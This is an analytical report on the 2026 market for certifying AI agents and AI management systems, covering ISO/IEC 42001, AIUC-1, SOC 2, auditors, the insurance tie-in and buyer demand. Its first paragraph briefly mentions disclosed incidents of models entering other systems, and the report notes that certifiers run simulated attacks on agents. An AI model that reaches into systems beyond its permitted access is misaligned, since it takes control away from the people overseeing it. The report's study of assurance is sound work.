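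Incidents best explain what happened in the second half of 2026. The summer's pauses followed directly from them, and the accord's language about models entering other systems came soon after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases. Much like a temporary subsidy, an incident makes caution more valuable for a while, until people forget it. The accord's auditors are due by the end of 2026 and compulsory audits in Illinois start in 2028, so throughout 2027 the audits will depend on companies choosing to continue them.

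## Certification of AI agents and AI management systems

Companies that sell AI agents to other businesses must satisfy customers who can refuse to buy until they see evidence that an agent is safe, whereas frontier developers worry mostly about their rivals and the government. The businesses that integrate agents therefore have much more influence over whether a standard spreads in this market. So far, auditors have been quicker to offer certification than buyers have been to require it.

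### What the two main certificates cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as who is responsible for a system and how staff assess its risks. IBM, for example, is certified for how it manages its Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit took less than three months and found no departures from the standard. IBM also presented Granite as the first open model family to meet the standard, which a buyer could mistake for a finding about how the models behave. A company could follow all its procedures and still sell an agent that leaks customers' data.

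AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The auditor examines the vendor's controls, and AIUC attacks the agent to see how it behaves.

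The amount of testing varies. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). An agent that the accounting firm KPMG uses to interview its own staff went through just over 900, CFO Dive reported. The difference may be sensible, because businesses have deployed more than three million of ElevenLabs' agents, many of them to deal with the public. But both companies hold the same certificate, so a buyer has to read the report to learn how hard the test was. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

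The two schemes also differ in who checks the auditors. For ISO 42001, national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, assess the firms that issue certificates. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for those firms. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself assesses the auditors, and it watches a firm carry out a real audit before granting full accreditation.

An ISO 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and Fin notes that it stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. Frequent testing is an advantage for systems that change often. However, the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser points out, so a buyer has to ask for the latest test results.

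### How many companies take part

In February 2026, only one outside firm could audit for AIUC-1, according to a consultancy's listing on the AWS marketplace. By the summer, Sensiba listed six firms, including itself, Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton. Sensiba then had only provisional accreditation and didn't give the others' status. It gained full accreditation in November and described itself as one of only a few firms to have it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) also offers these audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. At least seven firms have entered the market, but it is unclear how many have full accreditation.

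Public announcements name at least seven organisations with certified agents: ElevenLabs, Fieldguide, Lovable, Cursor, Harvey, Fin and KPMG. Sensiba has also audited an agent made by Cresta, a customer service company. The number is probably higher, because KPMG refers to other certified companies without naming them. Even so, there may be nearly as many auditors as well-known clients.

There is no reliable count of ISO 42001 certificates because many firms issue them under different national accreditors, and a firm can also issue one without accreditation. Linford & Company, for instance, describes its certification process on its *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* page but says there that it isn't yet accredited for this standard.

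### Why operators certify

Lovable's customers create software by describing it to an AI. Stan reports that the company's certification in August 2026 was one of three announcements aimed at procurement teams, who decide what a business may buy. ElevenLabs also wanted insurance, and its certificate enabled insurers to cover mistakes by its agents, such as giving a customer the wrong information.

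Fieldguide sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, whose staff can judge an audit report better than most buyers. KPMG had a different reason for seeking certification, since its interviewing agent had no prospective buyers. KPMG advises other companies on AI, and its certificate shows clients that it follows its own advice. But KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that not every agent needs a certificate and that testing should be proportionate to what an agent can do and the harm it could cause.

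These early adopters also gained publicity from being first. Lovable was the first certified coding platform, Fieldguide (2026) the first certified platform for audit firms, KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and ElevenLabs the first company with the insurance. A vendor that certifies after its main rivals can't claim to be first, so it needs some other reason to pay. If the seven adopted for publicity, we can infer little from them about whether the next hundred vendors will follow.

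Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate when AIUC launched.

### Do buyers require certificates?

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. But survey answers don't commit buyers to anything, and a buyer can trust certified tools more while still buying uncertified ones. BSI's own research found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme. The rest may not have anyone whose job is to ask for a certificate or read the report.

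AIUC's consortium of corporate security leaders, who help shape the standard, is a somewhat better sign. It grew from more than 60 members in early February 2026 to more than 250 by the summer. Its members could write AIUC-1 into their companies' purchasing rules, but joining doesn't commit them to do so, and it also lets them learn about a new kind of risk from their peers.

ElevenLabs' announcement contains some evidence that large buyers weren't insisting on AIUC-1 certification. The company said that employees at more than 75% of Fortune 500 companies already used its technology. Some of this may have been casual use that no procurement team approved, but ElevenLabs had still reached most of America's largest companies without the certificate.

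The law will require outside assessment in a few cases. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, will need it before they can go on sale. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, so they are creating less demand for assessment than assessors had expected.

Access to websites and apps could also create demand for certification. Platforms can often block AI agents that act inside a user's account, for example to make a booking. *Delegation Rights* proposes that a platform should not be able to refuse an agent merely because it is automated if the agent has a suitable certificate and the user's permission. Certification would then be valuable to a vendor even if none of its customers asked for it. No country seems to have adopted such a rule.

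### SOC 2 as a precedent

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a report on a company's security controls that many businesses now demand from software vendors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011. Before then, software companies often used an older report, SAS 70, as general evidence of security, although its purpose was to help accountants audit the financial statements of a vendor's customers.

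SOC 2 spread even though no general law required it. Large buyers used to send each vendor a long security questionnaire, and a vendor with a SOC 2 report could give the same document to all of them. The report saved vendors more work as more buyers accepted it. Buyers could also demand it without losing much choice of vendor as more vendors obtained one. Software that collects the evidence automatically later made the audits cheaper. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* quotes Melissa Robertson, who works for the accounting body, as saying that most organisations already rely on SOC reports.

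This looks like the two-sided tipping described earlier, but falling costs and the growth of cloud software could explain part of it. It also took most of a decade, so if AIUC-1 followed the same course, the small number of certificates in 2026 would not mean that it had failed.

SOC 2's success seems to have made it somewhat less rigorous. Vendors choose which systems the report covers and who audits them. Zeltser says that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the report's credibility. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has responded with guidance for the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria auditors use. Neither step shows how many reports are poor, and the proposed changes may be partly a routine update.

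AIUC-1 leaves the same choices to vendors and doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors also decide what counts as one. But a vendor can't choose a lenient firm to attack its agent, because AIUC runs all the technical tests. This protects buyers from testers that compete by being lenient, but it also makes buyers rely heavily on AIUC.

### How AIUC earns its income

AIUC can earn money from both certification and the insurance that goes with it. ZDNet Korea reported in March 2026 that customers pay for the insurance separately, at a price that depends on the type of agent.

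Investors have also funded AIUC. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported a first round of $15 million, and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported a further $40 million in September 2026. To use invented numbers, if AIUC had fixed costs of $10 million a year and cleared $20,000 on each certificate, it would need 500 certificates a year to break even. If each certificate also brought in $20,000 from insurance, it would need 250.

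Insurance may be a more important business than certification in the long run. Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. That is a founder's forecast, but it helps explain why investors might fund a certificate that loses money for several years.

### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

Zeltser reports that the security specialist Zack Korman has argued that combining these businesses creates a conflict of interest at every step. Companies pay AIUC for certificates, much as bond issuers paid the agencies whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC would also profit from the insurance policies that a certificate makes possible.

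The certification process adds another conflict of interest. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff look for gaps in a vendor's safeguards and help to fix them, and then AIUC tests the result. If the agent failed, AIUC's advice might be partly to blame. The outside auditors, by contrast, are not allowed to help a client prepare, according to the AWS listing. But they are in a poor position to criticise AIUC, because they need its accreditation to do the work.

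AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with an investor in the company, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argued that insurers would have to pay for accidents if the requirements were too lax, but that nobody would buy the insurance if they were too onerous. The founders point to Philadelphia in 1752, where Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company set rules for buildings and inspected houses, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products.

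This argument holds only if the party that sets the tests bears much of the loss. Stan writes that the certifying body also underwrites the risk, with cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London. In AIUC's own announcement about ElevenLabs, however, "leading insurers" offer the policy. Suppose that passing a doubtful agent earns AIUC $50,000 and adds $100,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $50,000 overall. If it paid only a fifth of them, it would gain $30,000. AIUC would also risk losing its insurance partners if certified agents caused many claims, but that might take years.

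Outside insurers have their own money at stake and could press AIUC to be strict. But they have little accident history to base prices on, and Dattani says they can use test results instead. If the tests missed a type of failure, the insurers would underestimate that risk until claims arrived.

Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent harm that the policy doesn't cover. A vendor may face a claim if its agent misstates the terms of a refund, but may not face one if the agent helps a customer deceive somebody else, although AIUC-1 covers some misuse of this kind. The founders' reply is therefore stronger for everyday commercial mistakes than for the most serious dangers of AI.

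The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument that frontier developers should not choose their own safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers assess the risk with their own capital at stake. Unlike in AIUC's arrangement, developers would have to buy cover even if they didn't want a certificate.

AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often certified and uncertified agents lead to insurance claims, once there are enough claims to compare. Few other certifiers would have such data. AIUC could also ask an outside body to accredit its auditors, as the ISO 42001 scheme does.

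### How auditors entered

Schellman was already selling SOC 2 reports and other security audits when it became the first firm that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001, in September 2024. It became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). ANAB also accredited Sensiba for ISO 42001 in May 2025, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full AIUC-1 accreditation that November.

These firms didn't have to wait for a critical mass of AI clients, because they could sell the new audit to existing customers and use many of the same staff. Sensiba says the overlap between ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 lets a client pursue both together. The firms also didn't need their own adversarial testing teams, because AIUC does that testing. Their fixed cost of entry was therefore probably much lower than that of a firm that audits only AI.

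If demand did grow rapidly, AIUC's testing capacity might become the bottleneck. With 1,000 certified agents, it would have to run at least 4,000 rounds of tests a year. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI helps to run and analyse the tests, while people make the final check. This should let AIUC grow faster than a traditional audit firm, provided the final check doesn't become a formality.

### The AICPA partnership and BSI's new schemes

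On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they called the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reported that the scheme was in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

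The partnership could increase the supply of certification, since many accounting firms already produce SOC 2 reports, but its effect on demand may matter more. A bank that has never heard of AIUC-1 probably has a rule about SOC 2 and staff who know how to read the report. Adding agent tests to a familiar document should make them easier for the bank to check and require. But if buyers treat SOC 2 as a formality, they may treat the combined report the same way.

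BSI announced three schemes of its own five days earlier. They joined a list of labels that was already long.

| Label | What the assessor examines | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A vendor's general security controls | Accounting firms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | BSI, Schellman, Sensiba and others |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | AIUC, with an auditor such as BSI or Schellman |
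| BSI's language model assessment | Whether a finished application, such as a chatbot, gives accurate, relevant and inoffensive answers | BSI |
| BSI's risk management assessment | How well a developer controls the risks of a particular product | BSI |
| BSI's biometric assessment | Whether a high-risk biometric system is ready for the EU's rules | BSI, as a pilot |
| Armilla's certification | An AI system that the company insures | Armilla |

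The biometric scheme is unlikely to split demand, because it prepares vendors for a specific legal duty. BSI is still seeking the designation it needs to issue the formal certificate that the EU requires. The other two schemes overlap more with AIUC-1. A vendor with a customer service agent could choose the risk management assessment, which comes with a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust. A buyer might not realise that this assessment is a different kind of check from AIUC's attacks.

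Other firms are giving vendors more choice. DEKRA, SGS and several TÜV companies sell AI assessments in Europe. Deloitte has expanded services based on its own framework, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026). Armilla AI (2026) offers cover of up to $25 million and includes its own certification in every policy, so a vendor can get certification and insurance together without AIUC.

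The AICPA partnership seems more likely to concentrate demand, while BSI's schemes seem likelier to divide it. The outcome depends largely on whether large buyers name one certificate in their contracts or accept any of several. If they accept any, the total number of certificates may grow, but vendors will be able to choose the one that is easiest to get.

### The British government's diagnosis

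Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in September 2025 that the country's AI assurance market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting AI. But it warned that customers struggled to judge the quality of third-party assessments, that assessors with the right mix of skills were scarce, and that developers were often reluctant to share the information assessors needed.

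The department's main answer was to build a recognised profession. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and set out the information clients should provide. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

These measures would mostly improve the quality of audits and the supply of auditors. They would give buyers little new reason to ask for an audit, except that the results would be more trustworthy. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and there seems to be no published account of how much of it the department has carried out.

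### What is holding adoption back

Certification is most likely limited by how few integrators ask for it. A shortage of auditors seems less likely, because vendors would then be queuing for audits, whereas Schellman and Fin describe a process that takes four to ten weeks, and new firms keep entering the market. Compliance costs also seem a less likely limit, because we would then expect to see vendors declining to bid for contracts that mention AIUC-1, and public evidence of such contracts is hard to find.

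An integrator has some good reasons not to ask vendors for certification. Each product category has few certified vendors, and the integrator's staff would have to learn what a new certificate means. The certificate is also too new to have a record of preventing accidents.

This judgement is only moderately firm. Procurement contracts are usually private, and many buyers may already ask about AIUC-1 in questionnaires that outsiders never see. AIUC also doesn't seem to publish its prices, so the cost to vendors could be a bigger obstacle than it appears. The judgement is weaker still for ISO 42001, because there is no reliable count of its adoption.

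Insurers could encourage certification even if buyers do not ask for it. Armilla, which sells alternative coverage, says that traditional insurers increasingly exclude or restrict AI risks. If ordinary policies stopped covering agents and the replacements required a certificate, vendors would have a reason to seek certification regardless of what their customers or rivals did. The AICPA's launch in 2027 will be a more direct test of buyer demand, particularly if the AICPA publishes how many SOC 2 clients choose to add the agent tests.

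AIUC's finances could become the limit later. It has raised $55 million, so it can keep testing agents for some time even if its fees don't cover the cost. If buyers still aren't asking for certificates when that money runs low, AIUC will have to raise its fees, spend less on testing or rely more on insurance.
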